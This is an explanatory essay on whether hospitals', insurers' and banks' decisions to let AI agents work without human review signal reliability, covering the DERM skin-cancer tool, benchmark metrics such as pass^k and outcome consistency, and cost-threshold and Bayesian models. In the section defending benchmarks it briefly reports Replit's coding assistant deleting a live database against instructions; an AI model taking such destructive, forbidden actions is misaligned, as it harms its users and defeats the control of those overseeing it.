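# Regulated industries' adoption of AI agents as a leading indicator of reliability

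## What does it mean to read reliability from adoption?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools and taking actions. Hospitals, banks, insurers and law firms have begun to give agents work in which a mistake can injure a patient, lose a client's money or bring a lawsuit. These organisations see how agents handle real cases, and they bear the consequences of many of the errors. An outsider could therefore judge how reliable agents are by looking at what these organisations let them do, and especially at when people stop checking the agents' work. On this view, adoption in regulated industries is a leading indicator of reliability, meaning a measure that changes before the thing it is used to predict.

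One example of this reasoning comes from Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London, which uses DERM, a Skin Analytics program that sorts magnified photographs of skin lesions into benign, pre-cancerous and cancerous. At first, a consultant dermatologist rechecked the lesions that DERM rated low-risk before the patient could go. By March 2025 the hospital had dropped this "second read". According to Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust's *Chelsea and Westminster Hospital leads the way with world-first autonomous AI technology* (2025), patients with benign lesions now leave the cancer pathway without a review by the dermatology team, and DERM is 97% effective at detecting skin cancer and 99.96% effective at ruling out melanoma.

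Besides those two percentages, the hospital had its dermatologists' experience of what the second read caught. It had used the tool since 2022, according to Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust's *West Middlesex University Hospital launches autonomous AI technology*. *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, by the publicly funded research collaboration NIHR ARC KSS, covers four English sites including this one. Second readers overturned 36% of the discharges that DERM proposed, or 754 cases, and hospital dermatologists then discharged 307 of those patients anyway. Seven of the 754 were cancers, mostly low-risk basal cell carcinomas. This is roughly one cancer for every 300 discharges DERM proposed. A hospital needs this rate to decide whether to stop the second read, and cannot learn it from a standard set of test photographs because it depends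 on the clinic's own pictures and referrals.

Yet doctors elsewhere who studied the same tool concluded that removing human validation may be premature. Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at a hospital trust in the north-west of England. Dermatologists there reviewed 311 of its diagnoses remotely and found four cancers among lesions that DERM had called benign, or about one in 80, though both this count and the earlier one are small. Money and staffing also affect whether hospitals keep the check. NIHR ARC KSS estimated that DERM in hospitals returned £1.70 for every £1 spent, and that this could rise to £2.00 without the second read. It also cited the national shortage of dermatologists, though some staff told its interviewers that they would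 not remove the check yet. The London decision may therefore reflect DERM's good performance there, the shortage of dermatologists, or both.

### Agents, and the difference between capability and reliability

DERM only classifies pictures, so it is not itself an agent, but it is useful here because the removal of a human check is well documented. According to *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026), an agent plans towards a goal, uses tools and adapts later actions to intermediate results. Much of the agents' work in healthcare is clerical. *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* (Landi, 2026) describes agents that navigate patient-record systems and insurers' websites. One of their tasks is prior authorization, the approval that a US insurer may require before it pays for a scan or a treatment. To get this approval, an agent might open the patient's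 record, find the diagnosis, fill in the insurer's form, attach the doctor's notes and submit the request.

Capability means what a system can do at least some of the time. Developers usually report it as average success on a set of tasks. Reliability means how consistently and predictably the system does its task under ordinary variation, and how bad its failures are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It gives the example of an agent that succeeds 60% of the time. If the agent always succeeds on the same kinds of request, its owner can send everything else to a person. The owner can't do this with an agent that has the same average score but a 60% chance of success on every request.

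### Assisted and autonomous use

In assisted use, a person reviews the agent's output before it takes effect, whereas in autonomous use it takes effect without human review. The same agent can be acceptable in one mode and dangerous in the other.

Suppose a hospital gives an agent 1,000 requests for repeat prescriptions a week. The agent handles 98% of them correctly and makes 20 errors. A pharmacist reads each draft and catches 19 of the 20. That leaves one uncaught error a week, meaning an error that passes every check and reaches a patient. If the hospital will tolerate two a week, because its pharmacists made about that many on their own, the agent is good enough. Without the pharmacist, the same agent would let 20 errors a week reach patients, ten times what the hospital will accept. To work alone, it would have to be right 99.8% of the time.

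Write *e* for the agent's error rate and *c* for the share of errors that the reviewer catches. Uncaught errors then occur at the rate

*e* × (1 − *c*).

A high *c* can make up for a high *e*, but without a reviewer *c* is zero and safety depends on *e* alone. An outsider who sees the hospital buy the agent for assisted use learns little about *e*, since a careful pharmacist could make even a mediocre agent safe. The outsider learns more from seeing the hospital stop having a pharmacist review the agent's work, which makes sense only if the hospital believes that *e* is small or no longer cares whether it is. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own.

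The distinction is less clear in practice because a reviewer's attention can fade. If the pharmacist gets used to good drafts and *c* falls from 95% to 50%, ten errors a week get through while the hospital still reports that a human checks everything. Earnshaw and colleagues raise a related worry about automation bias, the tendency of clinicians to let a machine's answer sway their own.

The other complication is that one agent can work in both modes at once. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) sets out five levels of clinical autonomy and places a "delegation boundary" at the point where the system may act without a person authorizing the particular case. It assigns a level to each pairing of a task and an action within a workflow, not to a product. This finer classification is useful for MUSC Health, a hospital system in South Carolina, whose agents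 complete 40% of prior authorizations with no human involvement, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Prior authorizations, patient check-ins*. Staff are presumably still involved in the other 60%. The statement "MUSC uses agents" covers both groups, but only the 40% is much evidence of whether the agents can work alone.

Adoption is one organisation's decision to use a technology in real work, and diffusion is the spread of adoption across a sector or an economy. The distinction follows *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute that expects diffusion to be slow where errors have serious consequences. Unauthorized use of agents, which *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports in health systems, is not adoption in this sense. When an employee uses an agent without permission, the hospital has not weighed the evidence, so the agent's use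 does not reflect the hospital's judgement.

### What makes an industry regulated

Healthcare, insurance, law and banking count as regulated here because the people and firms in them need licences, face liability for harm, answer to supervisors, and must document and test what they do. Each of these requirements can make a decision to deploy an AI agent stronger or weaker evidence that the agent is reliable.

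A doctor who signs off on an agent's work risks their own licence, so they have good reason to check the work carefully first. But licensing rules can also shut out an agent however good it is, so a physician's involvement isn't evidence that the agent needs one if the law requires it anyway. *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), a proposal before the American Medical Association, the main US physicians' body, called for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". In June 2026 the association's delegates adopted policies that keep AI under physician oversight, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026).

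If an organisation is liable for an agent's mistakes, deploying the agent is like betting the organisation's own money on its reliability. A hospital that sends a patient home because its agent missed a melanoma can expect a negligence claim. Deployment is weaker evidence of reliability if a contract passes the loss to the vendor, or if nobody can trace the harm back to the agent. Liability can also keep a check in place after it has stopped being useful. A law firm may want a partner to sign every brief an agent drafts simply because the court needs someone to hold responsible.

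Supervision adds a second informed party. In England that party was NICE, which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on treatments and technology. In *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use*, NICE recommended using DERM, with or without a professional's review of the lesions it classifies as benign, for three years while researchers gather more evidence. But one central decision can lead to many local ones. Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, reports that DERM is going live in all 18 NHS trusts in that region, on top of 25 trusts in England that already use it. Because the 18 trusts are joining a single regional rollout, they probably represent about one judgement of DERM's reliability rather than 18 separate ones.

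Requirements to document and test help an outsider judge reliability only if the tests measure errors, and many measure something else. In US healthcare, according to the Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration regulates AI as it relates to medical devices, and the federal statutes HIPAA and HITECH protect patients' information. A hospital might reject an accurate agent because of where the data would go. It might also adopt an agent that only fills in insurance forms without the testing required for a medical device, since such an agent may well fall outside the definition of one. Adoption by banks is perhaps better evidence of reliability, because their supervisors have long expected them to validate the models they rely on.

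### Leading indicators

The term "leading indicator" comes from research on business cycles. In 1937, as the US economy slid back into recession, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private institute, which statistics would show that a recovery was on its way. Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns reviewed several hundred economic series and in 1938 published a list of the 21 they trusted most. Their colleague Geoffrey Moore later sorted such series into leading, coincident and lagging indicators, which turn before, with and after the economy, respectively. Economists still use these labels. Building permits are a leading indicator, while the average length of unemployment is a lagging one because firms are slow to rehire.

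A good indicator has to move early enough for someone to act on it, and adoption looks slow by this standard. About three years passed between DERM's arrival at Chelsea and Westminster and the end of the second read, and a vendor of agents may replace the underlying model several times in that period. If an agent did become reliable, a hospital's decision almost has to come afterwards, but it can still come before outsiders find out and before the rest of the sector follows. Adoption might therefore lag reliability and yet lead public knowledge of it, so a forecaster has to be clear about which of these they are trying to predict.

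A leading indicator also has to move for the right reason. Building permits predict construction because a builder generally needs one before starting work, so the link holds through changes in fashion and politics. Adoption would have a similar link to reliability if organisations dropped their checks on agents because error rates were low. If they dropped them because of budget cuts, adoption and reliability could rise together for years and then diverge without warning.

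Finally, a leading indicator must give few false alarms. The Conference Board's index of leading indicators signalled a US recession from 2022 into early 2024, but none came. For agents, a false alarm is an organisation trusting a system that then fails. Something close to this has happened with an older kind of software. The health records company Epic sold hospitals a sepsis prediction tool that had looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in use, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

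### The claim and its rival

An organisation in a regulated industry might let an AI agent act without review on work where errors would harm the organisation. The claim to test is that such a decision is evidence of reliability beyond what benchmarks provide, and that this evidence comes early enough to be useful.

Outsiders learn more from an organisation's decision to adopt when the organisation has evidence that they lack. With DERM, that gap was fairly narrow. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, a monitoring study that the developer co-wrote, had already covered 1,150 confirmed malignancies and reported no discharged lesion that later came back as a cancer. The gap is wider for agents. Ardic finds that the evidence on clinical agents still consists largely of technical validation, prototypes and conceptual frameworks,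 with relatively little prospective evaluation in routine care. If hospitals keep good records of their agents' mistakes, those records may be the best evidence available, but outsiders may see only the hospitals' decisions.

The main rival explanation is that adoption mostly reflects cost, law and fashion. On this view, organisations drop review when staff are expensive or scarce, when a regulator permits it, and when their competitors have done it. The way organisations present their agents fits this explanation fairly well. Duke Cancer Institute is extending a voice agent for its nurse triage line to all eight of its sites. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) gives the pilot's headline result as a cut of nearly two thirds in the share of calls that went straight to triage nurses. MUSC's headline figure is that a 30-minute job now takes about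 one minute. Both figures measure labour saved rather than error rates.

Cost and reliability can both influence the same decision, so the useful evidence comes from cases where they would lead to different choices. As a small example, NICE kept an extra professional review for patients with black or brown skin because the evidence on DERM's performance is less certain for them, which a purely cost-driven policy would have had no reason to do. A harder test is how a hospital responds when missed melanomas start to appear. A hospital that cares mainly about reliability should bring the dermatologist back, while one that cares mainly about cost will continue without one as long as the savings exceed the claims.

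## What do benchmarks show about agent reliability, and what do they leave out?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and it lets people compare agents without deploying any. One widely used example, τ-bench, has an agent handle customer service for an airline. A second language model plays the customer, who may want an earlier flight or a refund. The agent has tools for looking up and changing bookings, and the airline's rules about what it may grant. When the conversation ends, a program compares the airline's database with the correct final state, and the agent passes only if the two match.

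Other benchmarks use different tasks and grading methods. GAIA uses questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and checks the final answer against a key. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, gave models 150 support tasks at a fictional seller of computer parts, and a language model graded the results using human-written rubrics. In December 2025, the best model they tested failed about 40% of the tasks. Models have improved a lot since then. Like the 60% score discussed earlier, this figure doesn't show whether the model would fail the same tasks or different ones if tested again.

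### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* tries at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. Pass@k comes from research on models that write code, where a programmer can run several attempts through automatic tests and keep one that works. Pass^k, which comes from τ-bench, suits customer service, where a second try can't undo a refund to the wrong customer.

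If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its tries are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries (pass@8) is 1 − 0.1⁸, or nearly 100%. Its chance of succeeding on all eight (pass^8) is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

An agent with an average score of 90% can have a pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, anywhere from 43% to 90%. It is 43% if every attempt at every task has an independent 90% chance of success, and 90% if the agent always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth. Someone who sees only the average therefore can't tell how often the agent will handle a week of similar cases without a mistake.

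To estimate both measures, testers run each task several times. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, use the standard formulas. If *c* of *n* runs succeed, then

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Take a model that answers a question correctly in five runs out of six. Any four of those runs include a success, so pass@4 is 100%. Only five of the fifteen possible sets of four avoid the one failure, so pass^4 is 33%.

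Pass@k can be a fair measure of assisted use. A lawyer who asks for four drafts and keeps the good one needs only one success, if they can recognise it. In autonomous use nobody selects the good attempt, so pass^k is closer to what a client or patient experiences.

### Measuring reliability apart from success

The most thorough attempt to measure agents' reliability separately from their success rate is the Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 from the airline part of τ-bench. The airline part originally had 50 tasks, but the team left out 24 in which other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys.

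Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The team then reworded each request in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations of real users. They also made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%, mostly through timeouts and server errors, and changed formats, so that a departure time of "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM". After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and a language model checked the transcripts for breaches such as refunding the wrong amount.

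These runs yield twelve metrics, which the study groups under its four dimensions of reliability.

| Dimension | Metrics | What the testers compare | Trend up to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, use of resources | Repeated runs of one task | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed formats, reworded requests | Success with and without the disturbance | Near the maximum for faults and formats, uneven for rewording |
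| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score (which combines the two) | Stated confidence and actual success | Calibration better, discrimination mixed |
| Safety | Compliance with rules, severity of harm | Breaches and how bad they are | Fewer breaches |

Outcome consistency is the metric closest to pass^k. For *T* tasks, where *p*ₜ is the share of runs that succeed on task *t*, it is

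C_out = (1/*T*) × Σ (2*p*ₜ − 1)²

If an agent approves the same valid refund in three runs out of five, *p*ₜ is 0.6 and the task scores (1.2 − 1)², or 0.04. Five successes or five failures would score 1, because the metric should not reward capability. Readers found a mistake in this calculation in an early preprint, so older figures may not be comparable. Using only five runs also inflates the score somewhat. If every result were a coin toss, the agent would still score 0.2 on average rather than 0, partly because five tosses can't split evenly.

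Over the 24 months the models span, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability rose only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where tasks are more open-ended. Recent models broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some did worse when the user phrased the request differently. Outcome consistency stayed low throughout. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to do a task.

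The mixed result on discrimination may matter most to an organisation that wants to stop checking an agent's work. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate on average, and it discriminates well if it is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every insurance claim, and is right on 70% of them, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which claims a person should see. Discrimination improved somewhat on τ-bench and stagnated or worsened on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, excluding the tasks an agent was least confident about raised most models' accuracy no more than excluding tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

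Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. It covers two benchmarks and uses only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, for each. A language model judged the safety breaches, and other researchers might reasonably choose different metrics. The team also set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero wherever the model allowed it. Agents often run at higher temperatures, so the results may overstate the consistency users would get.

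The narrow choice of benchmarks could bias the findings in either direction. According to Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of the same research, one agent's scores can differ substantially between benchmarks, so a good result on airline bookings is weak evidence of how well an agent would handle mortgage applications.

One objection to measuring reliability separately is that it will improve on its own as models become more capable, since an agent that is always right is also always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only at perfect accuracy, and that agents are far from it on realistic tasks. Their reply was fair for the models they tested, but it is harder to defend for models released later in 2026.

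### Results from late 2026

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. People compare the agent's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. In October 2025, the best agent reached 2.5%. About a year later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

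The rise in automation rate from 2.5% to 41.3% is a very large gain in capability. It also implies some gain in reliability, meaning getting the same job right twice. An agent with a rate of 2.5% can succeed twice in a row on at most 2.5% of projects. If attempts at each project are independent, an agent with a rate of 41.3% would do so on between 17% (0.413²) and 41% of projects.

Even so, the consistency metric could have fallen. The 2025 agent would score at least 0.90 because it failed nearly everything, whereas the 2026 agent could score anywhere from 0.03 to 1. Buyers therefore need the success rate to interpret outcome consistency. At the 2026 agent's success rate of 41.3%, most of its projects would still disappoint the client, so the result gives little support for letting it work alone.

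*Humanity's First Exam* contains much easier questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Google researchers wrote 136 families of four closely related questions, 544 in all, and kept a family only if at least three out of four people had solved its first question. To pass a family under the strictest measure, a model must answer each of the four questions correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in a row. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but passed only 85.8% of families on average under this measure. They passed every family when one correct answer in 16 was enough.

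Much of the drop from 98% comes from requiring 16 successes at once. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its mistakes had fallen at random, it would have passed about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶), but it passed 92.4%. Its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions, which it got wrong nearly every time. On single questions its pass^4 was 97.5%, almost the same as its single-try score. An owner can work around such mistakes after learning which questions cause them.

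These failures are hard to find, though. Among the top 12 models, in most families of similar questions with any failure, the model had trouble with only one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly every time. A model might misread one scanned form on every attempt but read similar forms perfectly, so a clinic that relied on it would have no warning even though its behaviour was consistent.

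Newer versions did much better. GPT-6 Astra passed 83.4% of families and GPT-6.2 Astra passed nine points more, while Claude Fable rose from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2. This progress is faster than the Princeton results would suggest, and gives some support to the view that consistency follows from accuracy. But the test uses single questions without tools, and Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary requests. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, which matters more for an insurer that assesses photographs of damaged cars than for a law firm that works with text.

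A single person answered the first question of each family correctly 90.8% of the time, less often than the top models. Nobody asked the same people four times, so their consistency is unknown. A hospital deciding whether to drop a human check would want to compare people's consistency with the agent's, since the realistic alternative to the agent is a tired employee who also makes mistakes.

The Remote Labor Index shows that agents can do far more than they could a year ago, and *Humanity's First Exam* shows that the best models now answer simple questions fairly consistently. Neither test has an agent repeat the same multi-step job, so the finding that agents' consistency lags behind their accuracy is still based on models from May 2026 and earlier.

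### What benchmarks leave out

Most benchmarks are too small to show whether an agent can work unsupervised. The pharmacy in the earlier example needed an agent that was right 99.8% of the time, or wrong no more than once in 500 requests. By a statistical rule of thumb, after *n* independent tries without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. An agent would therefore need about 1,500 tries without an error to show that it met the pharmacy's standard. The Princeton team's 26 airline tasks, run five times each, provide 130. Even a perfect score on those would be consistent with an error rate of about 2.3%, or somewhat higher because repeating a task is less informative than trying a new one. A pharmacy with 1,000 requests a week would have 1,500 cases within two weeks, provided someone checked the agent's work.

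A hospital's own cases would be the right ones for testing an agent, because the agent's accuracy depends on the mix of cases. Suppose an agent completes 99% of routine prior authorizations correctly but only 70% of appeals against a refusal. It would score 84.5% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. It would be right 97.6% of the time in a clinic where appeals are 5% of the work, but 87.4% of the time in a cancer centre where they are 40%. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain that this definition doesn't yet fit agents in general, partly because there is no fixed mix of demands to test them against. A particular hospital's caseload does provide such a mix.

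Quirks in local data can make an agent fail in ways that a test designer would have to anticipate. Ritchie and colleagues came across an example in their invented shop, where a customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs" but the database stored the name without the space. Several models searched for the name as the customer had given it, found nothing and reported that the shop didn't carry the cards. Stronger models treated the empty result as a possible search error and tried another way. Hospitals and banks have decades of such quirks in their records, and outsiders can't build a test from records they aren't allowed to see.

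Benchmarks also usually test the agent alone, so they estimate the error rate *e* from the earlier formula on their own tasks, but not *c*, the share of errors that a reviewer catches. A tool whose mistakes are obvious may be safer in assisted use than a more accurate one whose mistakes look right. Measuring *c* requires observing pharmacists or claims handlers as they work with the tool, preferably once they are used to it.

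The Remote Labor Index and *Humanity's First Exam* count all errors equally, regardless of their consequences. The Princeton study grades severity, but its scale counts the worst breach only four times as much as the mildest. In a bank, a payment to the wrong account could easily cost thousands of times as much as a clumsy sentence in a letter. The study does, however, keep safety out of its overall reliability score, because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1%.

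Finally, a benchmark uses fixed tools and data so that scores stay comparable, while a deployed agent's surroundings keep changing. The supplier updates the model, the hospital moves to a new records system, or a regulator rewrites a form. The Princeton tests with altered formats cover a little of this, but they don't yet include changes to a database's structure or new versions of outside services. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests at regular intervals to catch an agent that has got worse.

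Organisations can close some of these gaps with their own tests. Danny Major, who has worked with insurers and healthcare providers, says insurers are shifting towards "operational benchmarks", which test whether an answer was correct, compliant and safe for a particular customer. His account is a practitioner's opinion and gives no figures, but if he is right, the firms themselves hold the most relevant test results.

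### The case for benchmarks

A defender of benchmarks would say that they are controlled, repeatable and quick, while adoption is none of these. When two models are tested under the same conditions, the difference in their scores is mostly due to the models. But if one hospital drops a human check and another keeps it, the reason may be staffing, law or a cautious manager. Anyone with access can rerun a public test and dispute the result, as the researchers who found faulty answer keys in τ-bench did. *Humanity's First Exam* covered GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month that OpenAI released it, whereas Chelsea and Westminster took about three years to remove the second read for its skin cancer tool.

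The argument is strong on speed and on comparisons between models. Rabanser and colleagues go further, arguing that their metrics could have exposed several well-known failures before release, including Replit's coding assistant deleting a live database against instructions. That is plausible, but they matched failures to metrics in hindsight, when it is easier to pick the right test.

Benchmarks can also lose their value quickly. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI said in February 2026 that this had happened to SWE-bench Verified, a popular test built from real software bugs. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Kelly and colleagues try to keep their benchmark useful for longer by keeping 432 of its 544 questions private, though this makes it harder for others to check.

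A low benchmark score is often more useful than a high one. If an agent regularly refunds the wrong amount at a simulated airline, a bank can conclude without a pilot that it shouldn't handle refunds alone. A high score makes a pilot worth running, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum consistency and safety scores before an agent leaves its pilot. If every organisation simply followed such thresholds, their decisions to deploy would add little information to the benchmark scores. That doesn't seem to be current practice, since most teams with agents in production rely mainly on human evaluation, according to a survey that Ritchie and colleagues cite. Their decisions could therefore provide information that the public scores lack, if the evaluators look at the right errors.

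## When is a decision to deploy evidence that an agent is reliable?

A firm's decision to deploy an agent is evidence about the agent only if the firm would have turned down a worse one. How bad an agent it would accept depends on what it gains from each task, what it spends on checking, and how much of the damage from a mistake it has to pay for.

### The worst agent a firm would accept

Suppose a bank is considering an agent that processes payment instructions. Let *v* be the agent's value per payment, mostly staff time saved. An employee's review costs *c* per payment and catches a share *d* of the errors (the earlier formula used *c* for this share). Each uncaught error causes a loss *L*, and the bank bears a share *s* of it. If the agent's error rate is *e*, the bank gains from deploying it when

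*v* − *c* > *e*(1 − *d*)*sL*

The left side is the gain on each payment, and the right side is the bank's expected loss from errors that slip past the employee. The highest error rate the bank can accept is therefore

*e*ₘₐₓ = (*v* − *c*) / ((1 − *d*)*sL*)

Suppose the agent saves $20 per payment, and review costs $5 per payment and catches 90% of errors. Each uncaught error costs $10,000, and the bank bears the full loss. The highest error rate the bank can accept, *e*ₘₐₓ, is then 15/1,000, or 1.5%. If a contract requires the vendor to cover 90% of each loss, *s* falls to 0.1 and the limit rises to 15%. If the bank bears the full loss and nobody reviews the payments, *c* and *d* are both zero and the limit is 20/10,000, or 0.2%.

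The 0.2% limit applies to a bank choosing between an unreviewed agent and no agent. A bank that already reviews the agent's work can also keep reviewing it. If it stops, it saves *c* on each payment but lets through the errors the employee would have caught, at an expected cost of *edsL*. It gains from stopping only if *e* is below *c*/(*dsL*), which in the example is 5/9,000, or one error in 1,800 payments. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for software that reads financial documents, and notes that a fuller model might include errors introduced by reviewers.

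| The bank's decision | Highest acceptable error rate if it bears the whole loss | If it bears a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Use the agent with review, instead of no agent | 1.5% | 15% |
| Use the agent without review, instead of no agent | 0.2% | 2% |
| Stop a review that catches 90% of errors | 0.056% | 0.56% |

An outsider who hears only that "the bank uses an agent" can't tell which row or column applies, and the limits differ by a factor of 270. In the model, ending an effective review is strong evidence because the bank must believe the agent is 27 times better than it needed to be for assisted use. Ending a review in which tired employees catch only 10% of errors is weaker evidence. That review isn't worth $5, so the bank would drop it for any agent good enough to use at all, meaning one with an error rate below 0.2%.

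A staff shortage can raise these limits even if the agent doesn't change. If payments are piling up and each one the agent handles is worth $100, the limit for assisted use rises from 1.5% to 9.5%. The limit for stopping review doesn't depend on *v*, but it does depend on the cost of the reviewer's time, which also rises in a shortage. At $15 per review, the bank could stop reviewing at an error rate of 0.17%. The shortage of dermatologists behind the London skin cancer decision would have had the same effect.

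The model leaves out the cost of running the agent, which is reasonable when mistakes are expensive. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) compared language models on difficult maths questions and found that the more expensive reasoning models were better value once a mistake cost more than one cent.

Treating *d* as fixed is harder to defend, because a firm chooses how carefully to check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses an illustrative formula in which the share of errors caught rises with effort but levels off, so raising it from 90% to 95% takes slightly more than twice the effort. A firm that bears a tenth of the loss has little reason to make that effort. Its employees may not bother either, because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, skimming becomes a rational choice when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote.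 So *d* tends to be low when *s* is low. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect this to become an economy-wide problem, because a firm can profit from deploying unverified agents while others bear the risk.

### The firm may be wrong

All these limits apply to the error rate the firm believes the agent has. If the bank thinks the rate is 1% when it's really 5%, the bank will deploy the agent and lose money.

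Firms can easily form such beliefs from a good demonstration. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested 72 combinations of model, set-up and task on document work typical of financial firms, such as checking names against a list or reconciling balances. Of these, 57 got everything right on a single run of a single case. Only 32 also met a stricter standard, which required 99% accuracy, the same output on repeated runs, citations that appear in the source, and confidence ratings that help to separate right answers from wrong ones. A firm that deployed all 57 would have included 25 that fell short of this standard. The standard is one practitioner's view of what a regulated firm needs, though, and a firm with a careful reviewer could accept a lower one.

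When many firms run small tests, some will also deploy an unreliable agent because it happened to test well. Suppose 20 banks each try the same agent on 100 payments, and its true error rate is 2%, which is too high for assisted use in the example. About 40% of such tests would find one error or none, so around eight banks would deploy the agent in good faith. An outsider would see the eight deployments but not the twelve failed tests. With 1,500 payments per test, only about 8% of banks would make this mistake.

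A mistaken belief can also weaken the review meant to protect the firm. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model reviewed another model's drafts, with a prompt that stated how often the drafts contained errors. The reviewer checked less when the stated rate was lower. When the stated rate was 3%, it made seven fewer lookups per draft and missed errors 17.5 percentage points more often, even when warned to treat such claims as unverified. The reviewer was an AI model, but employees who hear that an agent is nearly perfect might well check less too.

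### How far one deployment should move a belief

Suppose an agent counts as reliable if it meets a fixed standard, such as an error rate below 0.2% on payments. A forecaster initially thinks the agent is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and expects a firm to deploy a reliable agent with probability 0.3 and an unreliable one with probability 0.15. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false, which here is 0.3/0.15, or 2. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, so a deployment turns even odds into 2 to 1 and raises the forecaster's belief that the agent is reliable from 50% to 67%.

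If the firm doesn't deploy the agent, the ratio is 0.7/0.85, or about 0.82, and belief falls only to 45%. The drop is small because most firms don't deploy even a reliable agent.

These probabilities are illustrative, and the record of earlier automation may offer better ones. But the threshold model implies how they should change with the bank's review and its share of the loss. A bank that reviews everything and bears a tenth of the loss would accept almost any agent, so it might deploy a reliable one with probability 0.3 and an unreliable one with probability 0.28. Its decision would raise belief that the agent is reliable only to 52%. A bank that bears the whole loss might end a good review with probability 0.1 if the agent is reliable and 0.01 if it is unreliable. Few banks would ever do this, but one that did would raise belief to 91%.

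The conclusion also depends on the forecaster's initial estimate. If a forecaster initially gave the agent a 10% chance of being reliable, the same deployment that raised the other forecaster's estimate to 67% would raise theirs to 18%.

### Why non-adoption is weak evidence

Legal barriers make non-adoption even weaker evidence. Suppose the law stops nine firms in ten from deploying an agent, regardless of its quality. The two probabilities fall to 0.03 and 0.015. Their ratio is still 2, so a deployment is as informative as before, but the ratio for non-adoption is now 0.97/0.985, which lowers belief only from 50% to 49.6%. In a sector with few barriers, where the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.45, non-adoption by one firm would lower belief from 50% to 15%. A waiver like the one behind Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals is therefore useful to forecasters, because non-adoption is more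 informative when a clinic is allowed to use an agent.

Law is only one of the reasons a firm could turn down an agent that never made a mistake. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews ten earlier papers on why organisations adopt AI. All ten mentioned problems with the quality or availability of data, and five mentioned a lack of suitable governance and regulation. Yu and colleagues also interviewed 16 people in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector, who brought up liability, professional habits and reputation. One participant from law said it had become "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work.

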